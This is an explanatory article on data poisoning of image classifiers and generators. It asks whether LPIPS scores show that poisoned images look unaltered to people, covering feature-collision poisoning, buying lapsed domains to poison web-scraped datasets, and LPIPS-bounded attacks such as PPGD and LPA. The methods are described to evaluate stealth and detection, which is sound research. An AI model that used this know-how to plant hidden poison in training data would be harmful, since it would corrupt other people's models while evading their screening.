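# LPIPS and the visibility of poisoned images: measuring stealth against attack efficacy

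## Poisoned images and what it means for a change to be visible

Data poisoning means placing altered examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the poisoner wants. With images, the alteration is often a perturbation, which consists of small changes that a program computes and adds to the pixels of a clean picture. Attackers use poisoned images to make a classifier err or an image generator draw the wrong thing. Artists and owners of photographs use the same technique against people who train models on their work without permission. Both groups tend to claim that viewers will not notice the changes, and many of them support the claim with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which uses neural-network features to measure the distance between two images and is calibrated on human judgements. How well an LPIPS score supports this claim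 depends on who is looking at the image and what they have to compare it with.

### How an altered image reaches a model and changes it

An attacker can poison a text-to-image model's training data by posting an image online and waiting for a program to collect it, without breaking into the company's computers. These models, which draw pictures from written prompts, learn from pairs of images and captions that programs collect, or scrape, from the web. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports that such datasets contain 500 million to 5 billion images and get minimal screening, with collectors typically dropping only pairs whose caption gives too little information or, according to an automated check, does not fit the picture.

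A surer way to get poisoned images into a dataset is to buy a lapsed web domain that hosted some of its images. Many datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images afresh, so the domain's new owner can serve a different image under the old caption. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two large image datasets in 2023. Six of the ten datasets in their study later adopted integrity checks against this attack, so the estimate is now largely out of date.

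What the image does once it is inside is easiest to see in a small case. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, wanted a classifier to label one particular photograph of a fish, the target t, as a dog. They took an ordinary photograph of a dog, the base b, and searched for a poisoned image p:

p = the image x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

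Here f is the feature extractor, the part of the model that turns an image into the numbers the model works with. The left-hand term pulls the features of the poisoned image p towards those of the fish. The right-hand term keeps p's pixels close to the dog's, and β sets how close. A person who labels p will call it a dog, so in training the model must place p on the dog side of the boundary between the two classes. Since p lies next to the fish in feature space, this tends to shift the boundary so that the fish also falls on the dog side.

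Shafahi and colleagues ran this attack 1,099 times, each time with a different target and a single poisoned image among 1,801 training images. It worked every time, and the classifier's accuracy on other images fell by 0.2% on average. They acknowledge that the conditions favoured the attack. They retrained only the last layer of the network, which had more adjustable weights than there were training images, so the model could fit every example, including the poisoned one.

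Nightshade applies the same idea to image generators and is proposed as a deterrent against scrapers that ignore opt-out requests. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) shifts the features of a painting towards a different style, so that a model trained on it fails to copy the painter's own style.

### Why the image should look ordinary

The crudest poison is an image with a plainly wrong caption or label, such as a photograph of a cat captioned "a dog on the grass". Researchers call this dirty-label poison, and both a person and a caption-checking program can spot it. Clean-label poison has a caption or label that looks right to a person. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) defines it by four conditions: the perturbation stays within a limit, the attacker adds no trigger (a pattern that sets off the misbehaviour when it appears in an input), the labels are unchanged, and the trained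 model performs as well as before on everything except the target.

A poisoned image with a clean label can still look altered. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) shows a handwritten zero under increasing amounts of noise. People can see that the pictures differ, but they still read each one as a zero.

How much an attacker gains by also hiding the change itself depends on the dataset. Carlini and colleagues observe that early attacks targeted curated datasets, where human annotators might notice something, and that attacks on uncurated web data do not need such strong stealth. An attacker who buys a lapsed domain and swaps a picture needs even less, since the dataset's compilers collected the original long before the swap. A visible change harms an artist whether or not anybody screens the training data, because customers see the altered picture too.

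### Measuring a change pixel by pixel

A standard 8-bit image stores brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The simplest limit on a perturbation is a pixel bound, written epsilon, which is the most that any pixel value may change. Authors usually give it as a fraction, such as 8/255. Shafahi and colleagues repeated their dog-and-fish attack under a pixel bound of 2/255 and again succeeded every time.

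Mean squared error (MSE) averages over the whole image instead. For an original x and an altered image y with N pixels each,

MSE = (1/N) × the sum of (xᵢ − yᵢ)² over all pixels.

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE).

A higher PSNR means a smaller error. Wang and Bovik (2009) point out in *Mean Squared Error* that PSNR adds no information to the MSE when images have the same range of values.

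Two perturbations of the same photograph can have the same MSE but differ in how visible they are. Suppose one changes every pixel by 2 levels, giving an MSE of 2² = 4, and the other changes only one pixel in 100, by 20 levels, giving an MSE of 20²/100 = 4. Both have a PSNR of about 42 dB. If the 2-level changes all go in the same direction, the picture becomes very slightly brighter and hardly anyone would notice, but isolated specks of 20 levels may well show against a clear sky. The pixel bound distinguishes the two, at 2/255 and 20/255, but it doesn't measure how many pixels change or in what pattern.

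Wang and Bovik demonstrate the problem using larger errors. In one version of a photograph, they added a constant to every pixel (20 levels, judging by the resulting MSE of 400). In another, they randomly added or subtracted the same constant at each pixel. Both versions have the same MSE, but the first looks somewhat brighter than the original and the second is covered in noise. They also show that noise of uniform strength looks severe on a face or another smooth area but almost vanishes in texture, a difference that no average of squared errors can capture.

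The structural similarity index (SSIM), which Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, introduced as a remedy, compares small patches from the same place in both images. For each patch a program computes the mean brightness μ, the standard deviation σ (a measure of contrast) and the covariance σxy between the two versions, and then multiplies three terms:

- brightness: (2μxμy + C₁) / (μx² + μy² + C₁)
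- contrast: (2σxσy + C₂) / (σx² + σy² + C₂)
- structure: (σxy + C₃) / (σxσy + C₃)

The small constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ keep the fractions stable when a denominator is close to zero. Identical patches score 1, and the image's score is usually the average over all patches. On Wang and Bovik's pair of photographs, the brighter one has an SSIM of 0.982 and the noisy one 0.403, which is much closer to what people see.

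In the worked example, SSIM partly matches what people see. Raising every pixel by 2 levels leaves contrast and structure unchanged, and in a mid-grey patch the brightness term stays above 0.999. The specks add a variance of about 4 to a patch. Without SSIM's constants, this lowers the score to roughly 0.67 in a very smooth patch (standard deviation 2) but only to 0.995 in a textured one (standard deviation 20). The constants pull the lower figure towards 1. However, a faint grain that randomly moves every pixel up or down by 2 levels also adds a variance of 4, so it gets about the same SSIM as the specks, even though each speck changes its pixel by ten times as much.

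SSIM is also limited as evidence of stealth because its designers built it to track quality, and a change can be visible without spoiling a picture. In Wang and colleagues' paper, a contrast-stretched image of a boat scores 0.917, though they describe its difference from the original as easily discerned. SSIM can overstate a change, too. When Wang and Bovik shifted a portrait slightly to one side, its SSIM dropped to about 0.40, with a negligible loss of perceived quality.

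### Three observers

All of these measures, LPIPS included, need the original image. Wang and colleagues call such methods full-reference, and those that assess an image by itself no-reference. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, draw a similar distinction for human viewers. A change is indistinguishable if a person who compares the result with the starting image cannot tell them apart. To be non-suspicious, an input only has to look like a real one. They were writing about inputs that fool a finished model, but the distinction applies readily to poisoned images.

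Whether a person notices a change depends partly on whether they have the original image. Someone who sees only the altered image can only judge whether it looks wrong. Someone who also has the original can look for any difference between the two, which is a harder test for the altered image to pass. If they find no difference and the original looked normal, the altered image will look normal too. But an image can also look normal when it differs greatly from the original, as a photograph with a new crop or a warmer tint can. People who screen scraped data see only the altered image, while an artist deciding whether to post a protected painting can compare it with the original.

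In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could spot poisoned images without seeing the originals. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of very small photographs, and poisoned 100 images in each set. Forty-eight inspectors from three data-labelling companies, three to a set, saw each image with its label and judged whether it was clean and matched that label. The inspectors caught 91.67% of the poisoned images when the poisoner had only switched labels, but missed more than 86% when the poisoner had changed only the image, which Zeng and colleagues regard as close to guessing. They also flagged 9.13% of the clean images. At those rates, a person screening a set with altered images and unchanged labels would reject about 82 clean images to catch fewer than 14 poisoned ones. The result may not apply to large artworks, because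 images this small leave little detail to inspect, and Zeng and colleagues leave the effect of resolution open.

The remaining observer is a detector, a program that screens data, and its success at finding poisoned images does not track people's success. Zeng and colleagues tested five existing methods on selecting 100 clean images from a class in which 90% were clean. Against the poison of Shafahi and colleagues, the methods' selections were between 73% and 92% clean, so some did worse than a random draw. Zeng and colleagues' own method, META-SIFT, selected only clean images under a wide range of attacks. It relies on prediction error rather than on how a picture looks. A model trained on clean data predicts poorly on poisoned data, and META-SIFT splits the dataset to maximize that error. Selecting a clean subset is easier than finding every poisoned image, but the result shows that a change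 most inspectors miss can still leave a statistical trace.

### What a larger budget can and cannot buy

It seems natural to expect that a poisoner who accepts a more visible change gets a stronger poison. Part of this is a matter of logic. Write L(δ) for the quantity that the poisoner's program tries to make small, for instance the distance in feature space between the dog and the fish, when it adds the perturbation δ. Let S(p) be the set of all perturbations whose size, on some chosen measure, does not exceed the budget p. If p₁ is smaller than p₂, then every member of S(p₁) also belongs to S(p₂), and therefore

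the minimum of L over S(p₂) ≤ the minimum of L over S(p₁).

Raising the budget cannot worsen the best attainable value of L, because the best perturbation under the smaller budget is still allowed under the larger one. This holds for a pixel bound, MSE and LPIPS, as long as the image, the target and the measure stay the same. It does not hold across measures, because a limit on one can allow changes that a limit on another forbids. An MSE limit of 4 allows the 20-level specks of the earlier example, which a pixel bound of 8/255 forbids. That pixel bound allows a change of 8 levels everywhere, which has an MSE of 64 and so exceeds the MSE limit.

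The inequality concerns only L. Efficacy, meaning how far the poison achieves its aim in the trained model, can still fall as the budget grows, most obviously because the images may never be used for training. If a larger budget doubles the effect of each image but leads curators to discard two-thirds of them, the attacker will probably end up worse off. An artist who dislikes how a protected painting looks may also decide not to post it, in which case it neither advertises the artist nor poisons a model.

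The optimiser may also fail to find the best image the budget allows. Feature extractors are highly nonlinear, so a program that takes a fixed number of small steps can stop at a poor solution when there is a better one within the limit. It may also stop once the result is good enough. Shafahi and colleagues ended their dog-and-fish search when the two images were within a set distance in feature space, which left any remaining budget unused.

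A bigger problem with inferring efficacy from L is that L is usually a stand-in. The poisoner wants to control how a model behaves after training, and the training depends on the poison. *MetaPoison* (2020) describes this as a two-level problem, where the attacker's loss on the target depends on the result of the victim minimising its own training loss. Solving it directly takes a lot of computation, so many poisoners settle for matching features in an existing model.

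Shafahi and colleagues found that an attack could fail even when the poisoned image matched the target in the clean model's feature space, if they retrained the whole network instead of only its last layer. In their test, a single poisoned frog overlapped with the target airplane in that space, but the attack failed. Retraining changed the network's early layers, which moved the poisoned frog's features back among those of the other frogs, while the airplane's features stayed where they were.

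To solve this, they used about 50 poisoned images and blended a faint copy of the target into each. With the copy at 30% opacity, the attack made the network classify a bird as a dog in about 60% of trials, and a fainter copy lowered the success rate. They say the overlay is often hard to recognise at 30% and noticeable at 50%, but they report no test with viewers. Here a more visible change did make the poison more effective, because each poisoned image contained some of the bird, which retraining could not easily remove. The feature distance had not captured this.

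## How LPIPS was built from human judgements

Like the attack by Shafahi and colleagues, LPIPS uses the distance between two images in a network's features, but its purpose is to measure how different the images look to people. Squared error often fails to do this. Features from object-recognition networks had already proved useful for training image generators, so Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, collected a large set of human judgements to test how closely distances between such features match them. They then used part of the same data to calibrate the distance.

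### From two images to one number

An object-recognition network processes an image in layers. Each layer produces a grid of positions, which correspond to regions of the image, and at each position a list of numbers, one for each channel. A channel responds to a particular kind of pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. To compute the LPIPS distance between an original x and an altered image x₀, a program takes six steps:

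1. Pass both images through the network and keep the output of several layers (five for AlexNet and VGG, two of the networks that Zhang and colleagues used).
2. At every position, divide the list of channel values by its length (the square root of the sum of its squares), so that the new length is 1.
3. Multiply each channel by its learned weight.
4. Subtract one image's values from the other's, square the differences and add them up across the channels.
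5. Average the results over all positions in the layer.
6. Add up the layers.

As a formula:

d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σᵢⱼ ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗᵢⱼ − ŷ₀ₗᵢⱼ)‖²

The index l refers to the layer, and i and j refer to the position in that layer's grid, which is Hₗ high and Wₗ wide. The normalised features of the two images are ŷ and ŷ₀, wₗ is the list of channel weights, and ⊙ means multiplying channel by channel.

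Suppose a layer has two channels, each with a weight of 1, and that at one position the original's features are (3, 4) and the altered image's are (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, so they normalise to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). They differ by 0.2 in each channel, so the squared distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If the layer has four positions and the images match at the other three, the layer contributes 0.08 / 4 = 0.02 to the total.

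Because the features are normalised, only the ratio between channels affects the distance. If the altered image's features had been (6, 8), they would also have normalised to (0.6, 0.8), and the distance from the original would have been zero. Averaging over positions dilutes local changes. If one position in a hundred differs instead of one in four, the layer contributes 0.0008, so a small but conspicuous mark can get a low score.

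LPIPS squares the differences between normalised features, so doubling every difference multiplies LPIPS by four. A poisoning program penalises a perturbation whose LPIPS value exceeds a limit, called the perceptual budget. Because of the squaring, raising this budget from 0.05 to 0.10 allows feature differences that are only about 41% larger.

One also cannot add up the LPIPS values of successive changes to bound the total change. *Smoothing the Disentangled Latent Style Space for Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2021) points out that LPIPS violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Suppose that the features at some position are (1, 0) in the original, (0.71, 0.71) after one alteration and (0, 1) after a second. With unit weights, each alteration measures about 0.59, but the final image is at a distance of 2 from the original.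 Two alterations that each stay within a budget can therefore together exceed twice that budget.

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment*, describe LPIPS as a weighted mean squared error between normalised feature maps. They add that comparing features point by point handles texture badly, since texture consists of repeated patterns that vary randomly in position and size. If one stretch of gravel replaces another, a viewer may hardly care, but the features no longer match at each position, so LPIPS can overstate a change as well as understate it.

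### Collecting the judgements

Zhang and colleagues called their collection BAPPS, the Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity dataset. Most of it is 484,000 judgements from a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) test. A person saw a 64 by 64 pixel patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. Each choice took about three seconds on average. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and about 90% of them got at least 14 of 15 obvious test cases right.

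The distortions came from three sources. Zhang and colleagues applied 20 ordinary edits, singly and in pairs, including changes to brightness and colour, noise, blur, small shifts and JPEG compression. They also trained 96 networks to reconstruct damaged images and used the imperfect reconstructions. For testing only, they added the output of existing programs that enlarge pictures, colour black-and-white ones, sharpen blurred video or create new frames between existing ones.

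The LPIPS study used small patches partly to make people judge low-level appearance instead of subject matter. This suits a measure of fine perturbations, but it means nobody in the study judged how a change looks in a whole painting or photograph.

To calibrate the distance, they left the network as it was and learned only the channel weights. VGG has 1,472 of these, one for each channel in its five layers, and AlexNet has 1,152. For each set of three patches, a program computed the distances d₀ and d₁ from the original to the two distorted versions. A small extra network, G, turned the two distances into a predicted probability ĥ that a person would choose one version over the other. Training then adjusted the weights, together with G, to reduce

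−h log ĥ − (1 − h) log(1 − ĥ),

where h is 1 or 0 according to which version people chose, or 0.5 if the two judges disagreed. The loss is small when the predicted probability is close to what people chose. The program reset any negative weight to zero, because a larger difference in some feature should not make two patches count as more alike.

About half of AlexNet's weights ended up at zero, with 79.7% at zero in the first layer but only 27.7% in the last. Some channels evidently match human perception much better than others. Tariq, Tursun and colleagues (2018) offer an explanation in *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?* They fed striped patterns of varying fineness and orientation to several networks and recorded how each channel responded. Channels agreed best with human judgements when they were selective about orientation and their response varied most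 at the frequencies the eye is most sensitive to, typically 6 to 8 cycles per degree of the visual field.

LPIPS does not account for viewing distance. A viewer who moves twice as far from a screen sees the same stripes at twice as many cycles per degree, so a perturbation can become more or less visible with distance. The LPIPS score stays the same because it is computed only from pixels. Zhang and colleagues' participants used their own screens, so the calibration reflects whatever mix of viewing conditions they had.

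### How often LPIPS agrees with people

Five people judged each test case, and a measure earned credit in proportion to how many of them it agreed with. If four of the five chose one version, a measure that also chose it scored 80%. The human score is the expected agreement between two people. When a share p of people prefer one version, this is p² + (1 − p)², or 68% for a four-to-one split. A measure that always predicted the majority choice would therefore beat the human score. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (Severo, Theis and Ballé, 2023) puts the score of such a measure between 74.0% and 88.5%, depending on the test set.

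The main results from Zhang and colleagues, in per cent, were:

| Measure | All six test sets | Edits and network reconstructions | Output of existing programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 63.2 | 68.9 | 60.3 |
| SSIM | 63.1 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Untrained network (random weights) | 64.3 | 70.6 | 61.1 |
| VGG, uncalibrated | 67.0 | 75.7 | 62.6 |
| SqueezeNet, uncalibrated | 68.6 | 78.0 | 64.0 |
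| AlexNet, uncalibrated | 68.9 | 76.8 | 65.0 |
| VGG, calibrated | 69.2 | 79.4 | 64.1 |
| SqueezeNet, calibrated | 70.0 | 79.8 | 65.1 |
| AlexNet, calibrated | 69.8 | 78.7 | 65.3 |
| AlexNet, fully retrained on the judgements | 69.7 | 80.6 | 64.3 |
| People | 73.9 | 82.6 | 69.5 |

Random guessing would score 50%. Uncalibrated AlexNet scores 68.9%, slightly more than halfway from squared error's score to the human score. Most of the gain over squared error comes from features the network learned for another purpose, since calibration adds only 0.9 to 2.2 points overall and an untrained network does little better than squared error.

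The row for the retrained AlexNet matters most for poisoned images because it shows that a close fit to human judgement on one family of changes did not carry over to another. When Zhang and colleagues let training change the whole network, it matched people more often on the kinds of distortion it had trained on, but less often on the output of existing programs than it had with no calibration. Severo and colleagues also caution that researchers do not understand well how such measures perform beyond BAPPS.

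### Testing whether people see any difference

In the 2AFC test, both versions may look plainly different from the original, and people can choose which aspect of similarity to judge. Zhang and colleagues therefore also ran a just noticeable difference (JND) test, in which each question has a correct answer. A person saw an original patch for one second, a gap for a quarter of a second and a distorted patch for one second, then said whether the two patches were the same. Three people judged each of 9,600 pairs, which added 28,800 judgements to the 484,000.

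People missed the change in 27.9% of the distorted pairs, answering "same", and they also reported differences that did not exist. Each person's session included 40 check pairs, of which 32 were identical and 8 had heavy noise. People called 70.4% of these check pairs the same, so they called at least 12% of the identical pairs different. The share is higher if anyone missed the heavy noise.

Zhang and colleagues scored each measure on this test by sorting the pairs from smallest distance to largest and checking whether the pairs that people had confused came first. Severo and colleagues list scores of 51.9 for LPIPS and 33.7 for squared error on ordinary edits, and 67.9 for LPIPS and 58.2 for squared error on network reconstructions. LPIPS therefore orders changes by visibility better than squared error does.

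Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.928 between scores on the 2AFC and JND tests across measures that use networks similar to AlexNet. A measure that often picks the version people consider closer also tends to be good at sorting pairs by how easily people confuse them. Because the correlation is across measures rather than images, it does not imply that LPIPS predicts with similar accuracy whether people will notice a particular change.

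The JND test is also less strict than an artist's scrutiny, since an artist can study both versions for much longer than one second. With only three observers, a result of "nobody noticed" is weak evidence that a change is invisible. If each viewer has a one-in-five chance of spotting a change, all three will miss it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), but about twenty of a hundred viewers would see it.

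### Why the tests give no threshold of visibility

Zhang and colleagues' paper gives no LPIPS value below which a change is invisible, and one cannot be derived from the scores they report. Halving every LPIPS value would not change which of two versions is closer or the order of the JND pairs, so every score on both tests would stay the same. But a value of 0.1 would then describe changes that used to measure 0.2. To find a threshold, researchers would have to take a fixed version of LPIPS and record how often people notice changes at each value, for the kind of image and perturbation in question.

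Later papers nonetheless use thresholds. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ₁-Distance Predicates* (2025) treats two images as generally similar when their LPIPS score is below 0.2 and noticeably different when it is above 0.3. It credits these figures to Zhang and colleagues, but neither appears in their paper. *R-LPIPS* (2023), which proposes a version of LPIPS that is harder to fool, cites other work for the claim that people can see a difference above 0.5.

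The choice between these figures can decide whether a perturbation counts as hidden. *RAID* (2025) is a set of images perturbed to fool detectors of AI-generated images. The average LPIPS of these images is 0.09 at a pixel bound of 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. By the 0.2 and 0.3 rule, the average image is similar to its original at 8/255, in between at 16/255 and noticeably different at 32/255. By the 0.5 rule, all three averages fall below the point at which people see a difference. *RAID* avoids the problem by calling none of its perturbations imperceptible and treating a low LPIPS only as evidence of low measured distortion.

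The kinds of distortion in BAPPS also limit the evidence. They came from editing, reconstruction and image processing, and nobody had searched for them to change a network's output. A poisoner's program does search, and it may use LPIPS as one of its constraints. Among all the perturbations with a small LPIPS distance, it will choose whichever best serves the attack, and this may be one for which LPIPS doesn't match human judgement. The agreement scores are averages over distortions that nobody selected in this way, so they may overstate how well LPIPS matches human judgement of poisoned images.

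### Whether LPIPS has an upper limit of 1

By definition, LPIPS has an upper limit that is neither 1 nor infinity, but papers describe its range differently. Some give it as 0 to 1. *Smoothing the Disentangled Latent Style Space* gives it as zero to infinity, and *GreedyPixel* (2025), which presents an attack that changes individual pixels, gives no upper figure.

In the VGG version of LPIPS, the network sets negative features to zero before LPIPS normalises them. Each image's features at a given position therefore form a unit vector with no negative entries. The squared distance between two such vectors is at most 2, which occurs when they have no active channel in common, as with (1, 0) and (0, 1). If every weight is 1, each layer can contribute at most 2, and the five layers together at most 10.

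Learned weights change the ceiling but do not remove it. Let mₗ be the largest weight in layer l, applied after squaring. For non-negative a and b, (a − b)² is never more than a² + b², and the squares in each list add up to 1, so no position can contribute more than 2mₗ. It follows that

LPIPS ≤ 2(m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + m₄ + m₅).

The limit is finite, but it depends on the weights, which differ between networks. Nothing in the training makes it equal to 1. torch-fidelity's *Source code for torch_fidelity.sample_similarity_lpips*, adapted from Zhang and colleagues' code, adds up the five layers without capping the result. An LPIPS of 0.07 therefore does not mean that an image has changed by 7%.

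### Choices that change the number

The same pair of images can get different LPIPS scores depending on the network. AlexNet, VGG and SqueezeNet have different features and separately learned weights, so their scales need not match. PyPI's *Perceptual Similarity Metric and Dataset*, the download page for Zhang and colleagues' software, lists AlexNet as the default and as the best performer for measuring images. It describes VGG as closer to the traditional feature-based loss when LPIPS is used for optimisation. *I2I Backdoor* (2024) uses VGG to measure how well its triggers are hidden, while *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) measures its perturbations with AlexNet, so the LPIPS scores in the two papers are not directly comparable.

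Image size also affects how well LPIPS agrees with human judgements, because LPIPS does not resize images to a standard size by default. *Evaluating the Stability of Deep Image Quality Assessment* (Tsubota, Akutsu and Aizawa, 2022) shrank images by various amounts before computing LPIPS and compared the results with human quality ratings. On TID2013, a collection of 3,000 distorted photographs, the rank correlation for the VGG version was 0.670 at full size (384 by 512 pixels) and 0.842 at a third of that size. For the AlexNet version, it rose from 0.744 at full size to 0.841 at half size. The best size varied between datasets and networks, and on one set of larger images, resizing made almost no difference to the VGG version's correlation.

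Tsubota and colleagues suspect that, at full size, the measures are too sensitive to fine, sharp distortions such as noise. Many poisoning perturbations are also fine-grained. Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, which tends to smooth such perturbations away, so an LPIPS score from a reduced copy may well understate the distortion a viewer sees in the full-size picture.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* (2024) found that effects at the image border distort the scores of very small images, so it enlarges images of 32 and 64 pixels to 224 before measuring them. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Texture Transfer for Single Image Super-resolution* (2018) instead cuts larger images into patches of 64 by 64 pixels, the size used in BAPPS, and averages their scores. These procedures give the network different input, so a score means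 little unless the paper states which one it used.

Mistakes over the range of pixel values are easy to make and hard to spot. Zhang and colleagues' software expects values from −1 to 1, but many programs store images as values from 0 to 1. Using these images unconverted halves every difference between pixels. *FreeTimeGS++* (2026), a paper on rendering moving three-dimensional scenes, reports that a widely used evaluation program in that field has this mismatch and produces systematically lower LPIPS values. The mismatch can make two papers' LPIPS scores incomparable even when their PSNR and SSIM scores match exactly. *FreeTimeGS++* keeps the faulty convention so that its results remain comparable with earlier ones.

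Default settings make the error more likely. IQA-PyTorch's *pyiqa.archs.lpips_arch* converts values from the 0-to-1 range automatically, but Lightning AI's *Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS)* expects the −1-to-1 range unless the user changes a setting. The same unconverted images can therefore get different scores from the two implementations under their default settings.

According to IQA-PyTorch, version 0.0 of the LPIPS software contained a normalisation bug, and version 0.1 is now the default. In October 2023, *Improve numeric stability of LPIPS* (SkafteNicki, 2023) changed a square-root step in one implementation to make it more stable for small values.

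The published formula multiplies each difference by its weight before squaring, while torch-fidelity's code squares the difference first. If both channels in the earlier toy case have a weight of 0.5, the position where the images differ contributes 0.02 before averaging under the formula and 0.04 under the code. A programmer who implements the paper's formula but loads the released weights will therefore get scores that do not match the code's. The PyPI page asks authors to state which version of LPIPS they used, but readers also need to know the network, the image size and the range of pixel values to compare scores.

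## Testing LPIPS on noise designed to fool networks

Zhang and colleagues did not calibrate or test LPIPS on perturbations optimised like a poisoner's. The closest test comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images perturbed so that an already trained model misclassifies them. Poisoned images instead alter the model's training, but the methods for computing the two kinds of perturbation are much the same.

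### What viewers notice

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, repeated the same-or-different test of Zhang and colleagues with adversarial examples from seven attacks, each at three strengths. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, each containing an original image and a perturbed copy. Workers called 4.1% of identical pairs different, which gives a rough floor for the results below.

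| What the attack limits | Noticed at small limit | Noticed at medium limit | Noticed at large limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to any pixel value (2, 4 and 8 levels out of 255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| Euclidean distance between pixel values | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Change to JPEG coefficients | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Displacement of pixels | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Shift of colours | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| LPIPS (0.25, 0.5 and 1), PPGD attack | 7% | 9% | 25% |
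| LPIPS (0.25, 0.5 and 1), LPA attack | 14% | 27% | 45% |

For each of the 21 combinations of attack and strength, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of pairs that people called different. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet. Euclidean pixel distance correlated less strongly with people's judgments than LPIPS did, even when LPIPS used an untrained network.

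This is good evidence that network features track the visibility of optimised noise, but it is weaker evidence about the calibration on human judgements, because Laidlaw and colleagues left out the learned channel weights. They also took the square root of the summed squared differences, so their limit of 0.5 corresponds to 0.25 in the usual squared form, still without the weights. Their limits therefore cannot be compared directly with LPIPS scores from other papers.

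The correlation is also between averages, so it shows that LPIPS can distinguish a conspicuous type of attack from a faint one, but individual images within a group may fall far from the trend. Laidlaw and colleagues note that the threshold of visibility may differ between images. Each attack in their study targeted a classifier trained to resist it, and perturbations against an undefended network may look different.

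*Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ₁-Distance Predicates* treats an adversarial image as similar to the original if its LPIPS score is below 0.2. The images in *RAID* perturbed at 8/255 have an average LPIPS of 0.09, yet people in Laidlaw and colleagues' study noticed 39% of perturbations at the same pixel bound. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different photographs and attacks, but it suggests that viewers may notice changes in images that score well below 0.2.

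Other studies differ on how visible 8/255 is, partly because they measure different things. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared 31 pairs of original and perturbed images side by side. They rated each pair 1 if they saw no real difference, 2 if they saw a difference that did not annoy them and 3 if it did. The average rating was below 2 for pixel bounds of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels, and above 2.5 for 16 and 32. Most people could still have seen the change when the average was below 2, since nine ratings of 2 and one of 1 average 1.9. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used 8/255 as its example of a highly perturbed image when briefing 330 participants. They then had to say which of 50 images had been altered, without seeing the originals.

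Pixel distances also rank adversarial images poorly. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 people saw a source image (a traffic sign or small photograph) with up to 20 altered versions that a classifier got wrong, and picked the five closest to the source. Their choices were consistent with one another but differed from a ranking by L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to pixel values.

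LPIPS does better at ranking, but its absolute values can still be far from people's. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) used images that a program had optimised until a network represented them in the same way as a target image. People and LPIPS then judged whether each optimised image looked like its target. For four networks trained to resist attacks on small photographs, the results were:

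| Network | People saw a match | LPIPS found a match |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 98.7% | 91.8% |
| ResNet18 | 96.0% | 87.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 82.0% | 54.1% |
| VGG16 | 38.8% | 4.0% |

LPIPS ranked the networks in the same order as people did, but it found fewer matches for every network, and only about a tenth as many for VGG16. It was therefore reliable here for identifying the best network, but not for estimating how often people would see a match.

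### LPIPS as the limit on an attack

Two of the attacks in Laidlaw and colleagues' study use LPIPS itself to limit the perturbation. Both look for an altered image y that makes the classifier's error as large as possible while keeping its LPIPS distance d(x, y) from the original x within a limit ε. Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD) takes a step that increases the error, pulls the image back if it has crossed the limit, and repeats. The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) turns the limit into a penalty and maximises

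error(y) − λ × max(0, d(x, y) − ε).

The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows in proportion to the excess beyond it. The program starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies it by ten whenever the result is still over the limit, for up to five rounds. If that fails, it pulls the image back within the limit directly. A poisoning program with a perceptual budget works on the same principle but replaces the classifier's error with its own objective.

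At an LPIPS limit of 0.5, LPA fooled a classifier trained to resist such attacks 98.4% of the time, and PPGD fooled it 68.6% of the time. People noticed 27% of LPA's perturbations but only 9% of PPGD's. PPGD may not have used the full distance the limit allowed, or LPA, as the better optimiser, may have found changes that are more visible than LPIPS indicates. The limits alone don't show which explanation is right. In either case, people noticed one attack three times as often as the other under the same limit, so a paper needs to report more than its LPIPS limit to show how visible its images are.

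LPIPS was still a useful limit. At the largest setting, LPA succeeded every time, compared with 88.5% for the attack limited by Euclidean distance, and people noticed fewer of its changes (45% versus 51%). The comparison is imperfect because each attack was tested on a classifier trained to resist it.

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained classifiers on LPIPS-limited examples. On a set of ImageNet photographs, their best classifier correctly classified 32.5% of images under all five other attacks, compared with 12.3% for one trained on perturbations with a Euclidean limit. This supports the idea that an LPIPS limit includes many kinds of faint change, such as displaced pixels and shifted colours, that no single pixel distance covers well.

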